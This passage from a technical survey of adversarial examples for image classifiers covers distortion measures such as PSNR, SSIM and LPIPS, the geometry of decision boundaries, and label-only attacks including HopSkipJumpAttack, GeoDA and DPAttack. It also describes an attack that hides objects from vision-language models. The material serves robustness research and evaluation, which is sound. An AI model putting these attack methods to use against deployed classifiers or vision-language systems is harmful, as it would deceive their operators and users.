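| DDN | 0.28 | 0.43 | 99% | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 0.16 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |

In the rounded tests, DDN and boundary projection keep their success because they round at every step and later steps can repair the damage. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the boundary-projection images only at the end, the attack still fooled the network every time, but the average ℓ2 size of the distortion was 1.43. Rounding at every step reduced it to 0.32, and adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding reduced it to 0.28. These sizes correspond to PSNRs of about 51, 64 and 65 dB. As with the cap on single values in the previous section, an attack does better when it meets the constraint throughout the search.

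Rounding can also cause a minimum-distortion example to be classified correctly again. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with one fixed penalty weight succeeded on 97% of CIFAR-10 images before rounding and 87% after. Rounding had little effect on MNIST, where images have only 784 values and the perturbations are larger.

The weaker I-FGSM setting that Barni and colleagues tested produced images with an average PSNR between 58 and 60 dB, and these fooled the source networks almost every time. The largest change to any pixel averaged about 0.3 of a grey level, so rounding to the nearest level would restore a typical image to its original state. When they repeated the experiments with rounding, success on the source network fell, but transfer to a second network changed little. Only 0% to 18% of the unrounded examples had transferred at this strength, so there was little transfer for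 rounding to reduce.

Measuring the saved file avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues stored every adversarial image as an 8-bit PNG, then read the files back to check the budget, calculate the image quality and test the attack. With a budget of one grey level, the images from their white-box attack had a PSNR of 50.7 dB, meaning roughly 56% of the values changed by one level. The attack reduced the AUROC from 0.9999 to 0.31. The AUROC is the probability that the method ranks an image from the right generator above one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. Very faint perturbations can evidently survive saving if the attacker changes values by whole grey levels.

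### Equal PSNR, different visibility

Like the norms, PSNR ignores where in the image a change occurs. *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) illustrates this with two noisy copies of one photograph. Both have a PSNR of 19.46 dB, equivalent to a typical change of 27 grey levels. The first copy has random, even noise and looks grainy. In the second, the noise follows the photograph's edges and textures, and the researchers judged it unnoticeable.

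Barni and colleagues, by contrast, saw artefacts at a much higher PSNR. Their stronger I-FGSM attack changed nearly every pixel by about 2.5 grey levels. The resulting images averaged 40.03 dB, yet had visible artefacts, especially in fairly uniform areas. Neither paper tested visibility on a panel of viewers, but differences in taste can't easily explain why the images with visible artefacts had a PSNR 20 dB higher.

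PSNR also ignores how concentrated a change is. In the previous section's CIFAR-10 example, the 12 large changes give a PSNR of 24.1 dB. Changing every value by 16 grey levels gives almost the same PSNR, 24.0 dB, although the first perturbation is a few extreme dots and the second is a moderate change across the whole picture. PSNR does separate the 12 large changes from the example's 3,060 small ones, which have the same total ℓ1 size but give 48.1 dB.

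PSNR also doesn't predict how a change affects a classifier. Wang and colleagues applied ordinary, non-adversarial processing to images and measured how well their method still identified the source. After brightening and JPEG compression, the PSNR was only 13.4 dB, but the AUROC was 0.957. Resizing followed by the same compression gave a higher PSNR of 34.3 dB but reduced the AUROC to 0.768.

### SSIM and the structure of an image

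The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. In its usual form, for an original x and a changed image y, it is:

> SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two images are bright and dark in the same places. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the constants are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. Identical images score 1. Standard software computes the index in small windows and averages the results.

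Because of the second factor, noise lowers SSIM more in smooth areas. Zero-mean noise with a typical size of 8/255 gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB wherever it is added. In a flat window, the original has zero variance, so the SSIM is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.00098), or 0.48. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, and noise unrelated to the texture, the SSIM is 0.99.

In an MNIST example from *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021), two attacks changed the same handwritten 3 by almost equal amounts in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so both results had a PSNR of about 20 dB. One result, from an attack that limits ℓ1 and ℓ2 size, was barely recognisable and had an SSIM of 0.39. The other was still easy to read and had an SSIM of 0.58; it came from an attack that used SSIM as its measure of similarity.

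The first attack had a 100% success rate on the test digits against an adversarially trained network, but people could no longer read some of those digits either. Counting them as errors by the network makes the network look less robust than it is.

SSIM and PSNR can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Quan and colleagues ran a hard-label attack on a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with 12,000 queries per image. When the attack minimised ordinary ℓ2 distance, the resulting images had a PSNR of 27.0 dB and an SSIM of 0.55. When it minimised a weighted distance that penalises changes differently in smooth areas, edges and textures, the PSNR fell to 25.1 dB and the SSIM rose to 0.80.

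An SSIM limit is harder to enforce than a PSNR floor, which needs only one rescaling. Hameed and György had to treat SSIM's two factors as separate constraints and adjust a penalty for each during the search. Both SSIM and PSNR give low scores to images that have been slightly rotated or shifted, because these changes move the pixels out of alignment even though they barely affect how a picture looks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, rotating an image by five degrees before resizing and compressing it lowered the PSNR from 34.3 to 14.8 dB.

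### LPIPS and other learned measures

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained network, often AlexNet, and compares its internal activations. The designers of LPIPS fitted the weights of the comparison to people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower score means greater similarity. Because the activations describe patterns as well as individual pixels, LPIPS can give a low score to a large change that follows the content of the image.

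One of Wang and colleagues' attacks strengthens or weakens 16 frequency bands of the image, so its changes follow existing detail. At a budget of 8/255, it had a PSNR of 31.9 dB, against 39.2 dB for white-box PGD, but the two attacks had the same LPIPS score, 0.0755.

A learned measure can itself be attacked. Kuznetsov and colleagues ran gradient attacks on VMAF, a learned score that the video industry uses to rate picture quality. They kept the PSNR at 40 dB and raised one image's score to 134, although high-quality images normally score between 85 and 95. The experiment did not involve LPIPS, but it is a reason for caution when an attack optimises the same learned score that is later used to judge its images.

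Yao used SSIM and LPIPS to measure the effect of a larger budget, and included failed attacks in the medians. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the median SSIM from about 0.98 to between 0.80 and 0.85, and raised the median LPIPS from under 0.01 to between 0.08 and 0.14. Attacks with the larger budget fooled the detector on five more of the 50 images. Yao notes that a claim about what people can see would need a separate test.

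### A separate limit for each pixel

A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that a person can detect. A JND model estimates this threshold for each pixel from the surrounding brightness and texture. Viewers notice a given change less easily against a bright background, and detailed texture hides noise. If jᵢ is the threshold at position i, the limit on the perturbation is:

> |δᵢ| ≤ jᵢ for every i

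A distortion limit set separately for each pixel works like an ℓ∞ budget whose ε varies across the image, and an attacker can enforce it by clipping. It addresses the main fault of PSNR by allowing larger changes in foliage than in a clear sky. Because it still treats each pixel separately, a slightly rotated picture can exceed the limit even though it looks the same.

The visibility thresholds may be too small for a successful attack, so *AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) uses only their relative sizes. It squares the thresholds, scales them so that the largest equals the FGSM budget ε, and divides any value below ε/2 by four. A pixel with half the largest threshold can then change by at most ε/16. The resulting noise is concentrated in textured areas and looks fainter, but the attack succeeds slightly less often. The method also no longer guarantees that the noise is invisible,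 because scaling can raise a pixel's limit above its actual threshold.

### When a uniform limit looks worse than none

If visibility depends on the content of each region, a single ε for the whole image is too loose for smooth areas and too strict for textured ones. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* that much of the visible distortion in transfer attacks adds little to their success. They replace the fixed limit with a perceptual penalty whose weight adapts to each image.

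Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, go further and argue that a large uniform budget can be worse than none. Their attack hides a chosen object from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It changes the picture until the model stops detecting the object or the search reaches its step limit. They tested it on two models with ℓ∞ budgets of 20/255 and 0.2, and without a budget.

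| Model and ℓ∞ budget | Objects still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5, 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2-T5, 0.2 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5, none | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| Instruct-BLIP, 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| Instruct-BLIP, 0.2 | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| Instruct-BLIP, none | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

On both models, the images made without a budget were closer to the originals than those made with a budget of 0.2. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to the high uniform budget, which can lead the search to solutions with more visible changes in areas with little texture.

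This difference must come from the path of the search and the point at which it stops, because an attack without a budget can return any image that a limited attack can, and neither version penalises visibility. A plausible explanation is that the unlimited attack can make large changes to a few influential pixels and stop early, while the limited attack has to spread its changes more widely. The tighter budget of 20/255 gave the best image quality on both models, but compared with the attack without a budget, it left five times as many objects detectable on BLIP2-T5 and nearly four times as many on Instruct-BLIP.

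## The distance to the decision boundary and the boundary's shape

Whether a distortion budget is large enough to cause a misclassification depends on the image's minimum distance to the decision boundary. The formula for this distance is exact for a linear classifier but approximate for a deep network, where its accuracy depends largely on how the boundary curves.

### The distance to a flat boundary

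Suppose a classifier has two classes and each logit is a linear function of the pixel values. The score gap, the true class's logit minus the other, is then G(x) = w·x + b, where w lists one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. The gap is positive where the classifier is right and zero on the boundary, which is flat. A perturbation δ changes the gap by w·δ, so to reach the boundary the attacker has to make w·δ equal to −G(x).

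Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

> |w·δ| ≤ (dual norm of w) × (norm of δ)

The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In each norm, some perturbation makes the two sides equal, so the limit is also the best the attacker can do:

> minimum distance = G(x) / (dual norm of w)

For an input of 3,072 values, with every weight of size 0.02 and a score gap of 1, the distances are:

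| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Minimum distance | Customary CIFAR-10 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 61.4 | 4.2/255 | 8/255 |
| ℓ2 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 0.02 | 50 | 12 |

An attacker can fool this classifier with the usual ℓ∞ budget but not with the usual ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget. This result depends on how the weights are spread. If only 30 weights are nonzero, all equal in size, and w keeps the same ℓ2 norm, the ℓ2 distance is still 0.90, but the ℓ1 distance falls to about 5 and the ℓ∞ distance rises to 42/255. The attacker can then succeed with the ℓ1 budget but not with the ℓ∞ budget.

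The formula ignores the valid pixel range. If the most useful pixels have little room to move, the true distance is longer.

### Adversarial and random directions

Adversarial perturbations are much smaller than the random noise needed to cause the same error. In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest path to a flat boundary is along its normal vector w, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to w when the input dimension n is large. If u is a random unit vector, the average of (w·u)² is ‖w‖₂²/n, so a step along u typically covers only 1/√n as much of the distance to the boundary as an equally long step along w.

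In the example, √n is 55, so a typical random direction needs an ℓ2 distance of about 50 (a PSNR of 1 dB) instead of 0.90 (36 dB). Noise that large could not fit within the valid pixel range. A direction that needs only ten times the minimum distance turns up about once in 35 million random draws, even if the attacker may move either way along it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, also analysed an intermediate case, where the attacker is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions but can choose the best perturbation within it. The projection of w onto such a subspace is about √(m/n) times as long as w, so the attacker must move about √(n/m) times the minimum distance to reach the boundary. Setting m = 1 gives random noise, and m = n gives an unrestricted attack.

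Restricting the perturbation to a subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore means it must be ten times as large. In the example, an attacker who can combine 31 random directions would need a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 9. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the ratio is close to √(n/m) with high probability, and their bounds are tight once m reaches a few hundred. The ratio varies much more for a single random direction.

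### Several boundaries

A classifier with many classes has a boundary between the true class and each of the others. If the classifier is linear, the attacker can use the distance formula for each wrong class and take the shortest distance.

The class with the second-highest logit does not always have the nearest boundary. If its logit is 1 below the highest and the relevant weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1.11, its boundary is 0.90 away. A third class whose logit is 2 below the highest, with weights of norm 4, has a boundary only 0.50 away. A large gap in the logits is therefore weak evidence that an image is far from the boundary.

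Many deep networks are piecewise linear. A network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, used this structure to search for minimum ℓ2 perturbations. Within a region, their attack finds the smallest perturbation that reaches each wrong class while staying inside the region and the valid pixel range, then keeps the smallest of these.

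Repeating this in every region would give the exact minimum distance, but there are far too many regions. The attack instead checks 400 or 500 of them, which it picks by sampling random points near the best adversarial example so far. This works because the decision boundary continues from one region into the next. On networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and on provably robust networks, the search showed that established attacks, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, had overestimated ℓ2 robustness, sometimes by a large margin.

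### Curved boundaries

Curvature measures how quickly a boundary departs from a flat surface. At each point on the boundary, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They define the curvature as κ = 1/R, where R is the smallest radius of these balls over the whole boundary. A flat boundary has a curvature of 0, and a sphere of radius R has a curvature of 1/R.

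The effect of curvature on distance depends on which way the boundary bends. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from the image and the boundary is part of a sphere of radius 5. The image may be inside the sphere, with the boundary curving around it, or outside, with the boundary bulging towards it. The table gives the distance to the boundary in directions at various angles from the shortest route.

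| Angle | Flat boundary | Boundary curving around the image | Boundary bulging towards the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 1.61 | never reached |
| About 89°, typical of random noise with n = 3,072 | 55 | 2.9 | never reached |

Treating the boundary as flat overestimates the distance when the boundary curves around the image and underestimates it when the boundary bulges towards the image. The error is modest in directions close to the shortest route and very large in random directions.

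The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues for curved boundaries extends the √(n/m) rule to nonlinear classifiers if R is at least about 5n/m times the minimum distance. For a single random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, that means a radius more than 15,000 times the minimum distance. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the researchers found that the rule gave accurate estimates for the deep networks they tested. One reason may be that a random direction averages over all the ways the boundary bends, so bends towards and away from the image can largely cancel.

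A linear estimate can also fail when the boundary is flat. An attacker who has only the gradient at x estimates the ℓ2 distance as the gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient, which in the example is 1/1.11 = 0.90. The boundary is actually 0.68 away if the slope doubles halfway along that route and 1.35 away if the slope halves there, so the estimate can be too long or too short.

### Measurements of real boundaries

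In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (November 2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured boundaries around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. They used two ResNet architectures with ordinary and adversarial training. For each image they searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 perturbations. They also drew 100 random combinations of these directions and located the boundary along each by bisection.

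The distance grew slowly with each added direction, and most of the growth came in the first few. For the naturally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. This is strong evidence against flat boundaries. A single flat boundary has only one such direction, because any direction at right angles to the shortest route runs parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes could have at most nine.

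The boundary usually stayed close between the measured directions as well, although the sample favours this result because the researchers averaged only the distances to boundary points that were valid images. This could leave as few as 40% of the directions with ordinary training and 60% with adversarial training.

Paiton and colleagues also computed the boundary's curvature in each direction at individual points. Every point had curvature of both signs, so treating the boundary as flat there overestimates the distance to it in some directions and underestimates it in others. In naturally trained networks, the average curvature was more often negative, which they define as bowing outward from the image. The boundary bent more sharply in the directions their attack found than in random directions. This is consistent with the √(n/m) rule being accurate for random subspaces even though the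 boundary is visibly curved where attacks operate.

Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy did. Earlier in 2026, *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* proposed a different measure, the volume of a thin tube around the boundary near the data. The tube should have a larger volume when the boundary is more complex, and comparing tubes of different widths might later provide another way to measure curvature.

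### Why boundaries lie close to the data

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the high dimension of the input, which lets many tiny changes, each aligned with its weight, add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score gap and the ℓ1 norm of the weights grow together, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary stays the same.

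They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, the attack needed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was nearly the same at both sizes, about 0.16, and the PSNR was roughly 16 dB, so having 50 times as many pixels did not make the perturbations harder to see.

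Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Moving an image to the boundary turned its right half grey, so a person would also have seen it as halfway between the classes.

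In their own explanation, real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly within that part and still be tilted so that, outside that part, it passes very close to the real images.

Suppose each input has two values, one class lies near (1, 0), the other lies near (−1, 0), and the second value hardly varies in the data. A classifier with weights (1, 0) places each class at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A classifier with weights (1, 10) labels the data just as well, because the second value is almost always zero, but each class is now only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the boundary. This boundary is tilted 84 degrees from the first, so the shortest perturbation mostly changes the second value, which did not matter in training.

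For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin showed that the strength of adversarial examples depends only on the angle between the classifier's boundary and the boundary of a classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class average, and that this angle can grow without reducing accuracy. In their experiments, strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, kept the angle small, while weak regularisation let the classifier overfit by tilting its boundary.

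The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so extending it to deep networks is a hypothesis. That hypothesis fits the difference between random and adversarial noise, since a random perturbation of a high-dimensional image is unlikely to point towards a nearby tilted boundary. The dimension argument still holds for that comparison, because the √n factor concerns the direction of a perturbation and does not assume that the boundary is close.

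### Finding the boundary from labels alone

A hard-label attacker has no gradients but can still locate the boundary. Starting with the original image and any misclassified image, the attacker repeatedly queries the classifier at the midpoint of the line between them and keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten queries narrow the crossing point to about a thousandth of the original interval.

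Bisection finds the boundary in one direction, but that direction may be a poor one. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that searching along a random direction gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than gradient attacks do, as the √n factor predicts. Their Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image, which can be pure noise, and walks along the boundary towards the original. Each step has two parts:

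1. The attack moves the image sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original constant.
2. If the result is still misclassified, the attack moves it slightly closer to the original and checks the label again.

The sideways moves also test whether the boundary is locally flat. Near a flat boundary, about half of them should leave the image misclassified. If the share is much lower, the moves are long enough for the boundary's shape to affect the result, and the attack shortens them. If the share is close to half or higher, the attack lengthens them. It adjusts the length of the move towards the original image in the same way, based on how often that move succeeds.

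On 250 ImageNet images, an attack that used only a ResNet-50's predicted labels produced a median squared change per pixel value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. For two gradient attacks on the same network, the median was 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ with DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ with Carlini and Wagner's attack. An attack can therefore find nearly minimal perturbations from labels alone, given enough queries.

### Estimating the direction of the boundary

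The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although a failed step also carries information about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJumpAttack, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, uses both outcomes. From a point on the boundary, it submits many small random changes u and computes

> estimated direction = average of s·u, where s = 1 if the changed image is misclassified and s = −1 if it is not

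If the boundary is flat at this scale, the parts of the changes that run along the boundary tend to cancel, and the average points across it at a right angle. The attack moves in that direction, further into the misclassified region, and then searches back towards the original image by bisection to find a closer boundary point.

Chen and colleagues bounded the error that arises when the slope of the scores varies near the boundary. The bound grows with the square of the product of the number of pixel values and the size of the test changes, so larger images need smaller changes. They also proved that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the method converges to a stationary point, where the line from the original image meets the boundary at right angles. This may not be the point on the boundary nearest to the original image.

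*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) uses flatness more directly. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary in a similar way, then searches from the original image along that direction until the label changes. If the boundary were flat and the estimate exact, one round would find the minimum ℓ2 distance. On a curved boundary, each round estimates the direction at the boundary point found in the previous round.

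The GeoDA theorem covers an attacker with unlimited queries. If κr < 1, where r is the minimum distance, the distances r₁, r₂ and so on approach r at a steady rate:

> (rₜ₊₁ − r) / (rₜ − r) → λ, with λ < 1

Rahmati and colleagues used λ = 0.6 in their experiments. At that value, five rounds would reduce the excess distance to about 8% of its starting value. The condition is far weaker than the one for random noise because the attack searches near the shortest route, where curvature matters less.

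With a limited number of queries, the estimated direction is noisy, and each round adds an error proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of queries in that round. More rounds can remove the effect of curvature but not this noise. Later rounds have less distance left to gain, so the same noise matters more in them. The best allocation gives each round λ^(−2/3) times as many queries as the one before, or about 1.4 times as many for λ = 0.6.

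Rahmati and colleagues compared the attacks on 350 correctly classified ImageNet images. The entries are median ℓ2 distances for a ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies only | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

The last version is limited to smooth, low-frequency changes. Restricting the attack to a random subspace would increase the shortest distance to the boundary, but this subspace evidently contains useful directions, and having fewer dimensions makes the estimate less noisy. The advantage almost disappears at 20,000 queries, when the unrestricted attack also has a good estimate.

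### A tangent to the boundary

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, improved the direction of the jump in HopSkipJumpAttack. That attack jumps straight away from the boundary before bisecting back, which is not the best direction even when the boundary is flat. Their method places an imaginary hemisphere around the current boundary point, on the misclassified side, and draws a line from the original image tangent to it. In more than two dimensions there are many such lines, and the best one lies in the plane that contains the original image, the current boundary point and the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

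Suppose the original image is 1 unit from a flat boundary and the current boundary point is 3 units to the side, so the two are √10, or about 3.16, units apart. With a jump of length 1, moving straight away from the boundary and then bisecting reduces the distance to 1.80. Moving to the tangent point instead, and then bisecting, reduces it to 1.67.

If the boundary curves sharply, the line to the tangent point may no longer lead to the closest crossing. Shrinking the hemisphere would make the boundary flatter at that scale but also slow the attack. Ma and colleagues instead replaced the hemisphere with a taller half-ellipsoid, which raises the tangent point further above the boundary. The attack worked best with a height-to-width ratio of 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They suggest the ratios differ because ImageNet models have flatter boundaries.

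The tangent method helped most in targeted attacks on ImageNet. Against the Inception-v3 classifier, the mean ℓ2 distance after 10,000 queries was 30.4 with HopSkipJumpAttack and 25.6 with the tangent method. In untargeted attacks on the same network, the distances were 7.97 and 7.79, and on CIFAR-10 the methods were nearly equal. A better jump in each round apparently makes less difference once an attack is near the closest point on the boundary.

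### Query limits and distortion limits

Every query costs the attacker time and sometimes money. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute and that a service might block users who submit many similar images. Evaluations therefore usually set a query limit Q as well as a distortion limit ε. If D(q) is the smallest distortion an attack has found after q queries, the attack succeeds on an image when

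> D(Q) ≤ ε

D never rises as the attack continues, so raising either the query limit or ε can turn a failure into a success. But extra queries cannot help if the minimum distance to the decision boundary exceeds ε.

The GeoDA table shows how the distortion and query limits interact. An attack whose median distance is below ε succeeds on more than half of the images. At the customary ImageNet budget of 3.0 in ℓ2, only the low-frequency version does so with 5,000 queries, but all the attacks except the Boundary Attack do so with 20,000. With a distortion budget of 10, the low-frequency version would need only 1,000 queries.

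Recent attacks aim to reach a fixed ε quickly. In the ℓ∞ norm, they usually change every pixel value by the same amount r, up or down, and search for the pattern of signs that causes an error at the smallest r. RayS (2020) flips the signs in successively smaller blocks and measures each new pattern's distance to the boundary by bisection, which takes about ten queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these measurements by testing two patterns at the same r. If only one causes an error, the boundary is closer in that pattern's direction, so the exact distances are unnecessary.

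If both patterns cause errors, the attack tries a smaller r. If neither causes an error at the smaller size, it tries a larger one. If neither works at the original size, it keeps the previous best pattern. An improved version, ADBA-md, chooses each trial size so that a pattern has an even chance of causing an error. If the two outcomes were independent, exactly one pattern would cause an error in half the trials, so a comparison would take two trials, or four queries, on average. The measured average was between 3.4 and 3.9 queries. The search ends when r reaches ε or the queries run out.

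With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, ADBA-md fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.5% of 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, and RayS did so on 98.8%. The median number of queries was 273 for ADBA-md and 721 for RayS. With a limit this high, the attacks succeed almost equally often and differ mainly in how many queries they need.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) presents DPAttack, which improves the starting pattern by generating noise with the same balance of frequencies as the image and using the signs of that noise. On a ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 along these patterns, compared with 0.341 along Gaussian noise. Many searches therefore begin close to a limit of 0.05. DPAttack refines the pattern by flipping whole runs of equal signs, which avoids breaking up the structure of the starting noise.

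Liu and colleagues compared success rates on 200 ImageNet images, again with a ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. The DPAttack figures are for the version that sets the scale of its pattern separately for each image.

| Query limit | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
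| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded more than twice as often as ADBA. At 5,000, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack all succeeded on every image, so a comparison at that limit alone would not show the difference. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network with a limit of 1,000 queries, the success rates were much closer, at 44.5% for RayS, 45.0% for ADBA and 48.5% for DPAttack. When the boundary is farther away, a good start has less effect on whether an attack succeeds.

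The low success rates for HopSkipJumpAttack should be read with caution. Rahmati and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, which implies success on more than half of the images at ε = 0.05. Liu and colleagues measured 21.0% success at that limit, and the ADBA experiments gave 12.7% at 10,000 queries. The three studies used different samples of ImageNet, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the attack's settings or implementation probably differed.

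Average query counts, like average PSNRs, can mislead when they cover only successful attacks. In the ADBA experiments on the ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack and RayS averaged similar numbers of queries (1,220 and 1,244), but HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 12.7% of the images and RayS on 98.8%.

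## Whether a larger allowed distortion makes an attack stronger

If an attack always finds an error when one exists within the distortion limit, raising the limit cannot lower its success rate. Real attacks search imperfectly, and some fail on an image at a large limit after succeeding at a small one. In recent experiments, one success rate grew twentyfold as the limit rose and another hardly changed, mostly because the experiments differed in what the attacker knew and what counted as success.

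### The rule for a perfect attack

Let S(ε) be the set of perturbations that a budget of ε allows on an image x:

> S(ε) = all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every perturbation of size at most ε₁ also has size at most ε₂, so the allowed set S(ε₁) lies inside S(ε₂). An attacker with the larger limit can reuse the best perturbation from the smaller set, so the highest loss within S(ε₂) is at least as high as the highest loss within S(ε₁). The same is true of the confidence margin.

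A perfect attack succeeds on an image when its minimum distance, d(x), is at most ε. For a whole set of images:

> success rate at ε = share of images with d(x) ≤ ε
>
> robust accuracy at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

As ε grows, an image that meets the first condition still meets it, so the success rate cannot fall. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. An image that the classifier already gets wrong has a minimum distance of 0, so the curve starts at the ordinary accuracy. It drops each time ε reaches the minimum distance of another image.

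Suppose five images have minimum distances of 0, 1, 3, 3 and 12 grey levels. Robust accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at a budget of 1, 20% at a budget of 3 and 0% at a budget of 12. Raising the budget from 3 to 11 doesn't lower robust accuracy, even for a perfect attack. The proof shows that success can't fall as the budget grows, though it may stay the same. On a large test set the distances are usually spread out, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* tells evaluators to check that success strictly increases with the budget.

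Nesting also holds when an attacker lowers a PSNR floor or loosens a cap on individual pixel values. It doesn't hold between the usual budgets in different norms. The proof also doesn't cover transfer, where seeking more confidence on the source model can reduce success on the target model.

### Checking an attack against the rule

If a real attack gets weaker when it is allowed more distortion, its search must be at fault. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this reasoning to re-examine nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had reported robustness to white-box attacks. Seven of the defences depended on gradients that misled the attacker, and the paper's attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training.

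They list five signs that an attack is searching badly:

- A much larger budget does not produce a much higher success rate.
- The attack fails on some images even without a distortion limit.
- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which cannot see inside the model, succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack misses.

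Some budgets are so large that the correct result is known in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. The classifier must give that grey image the same label whichever original it came from. If the test set has ten equally common classes, that label is wrong for 90% of the images, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

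The limit is 10% rather than zero because a classifier that labels every image "cat" still classifies cat images correctly at any budget. At a budget of 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for every classifier that uses more than one label.

The grey image also sets limits in other measures. Its ℓ2 distance from any CIFAR-10 original is at most 27.7, and its PSNR is at least 6 dB at any image size. MNIST has a tighter ℓ2 limit because the median distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different class is less than 9. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore treats any claim of a larger median minimum distance as impossible.

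### How a larger budget can make an attack fail

Suppose that moving an image along its gradient changes the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" at a distance of 0.3 and back to "cat" at 0.5. In this direction, the wrong class is a thin band. A one-step attack that always uses its whole budget gives these results:

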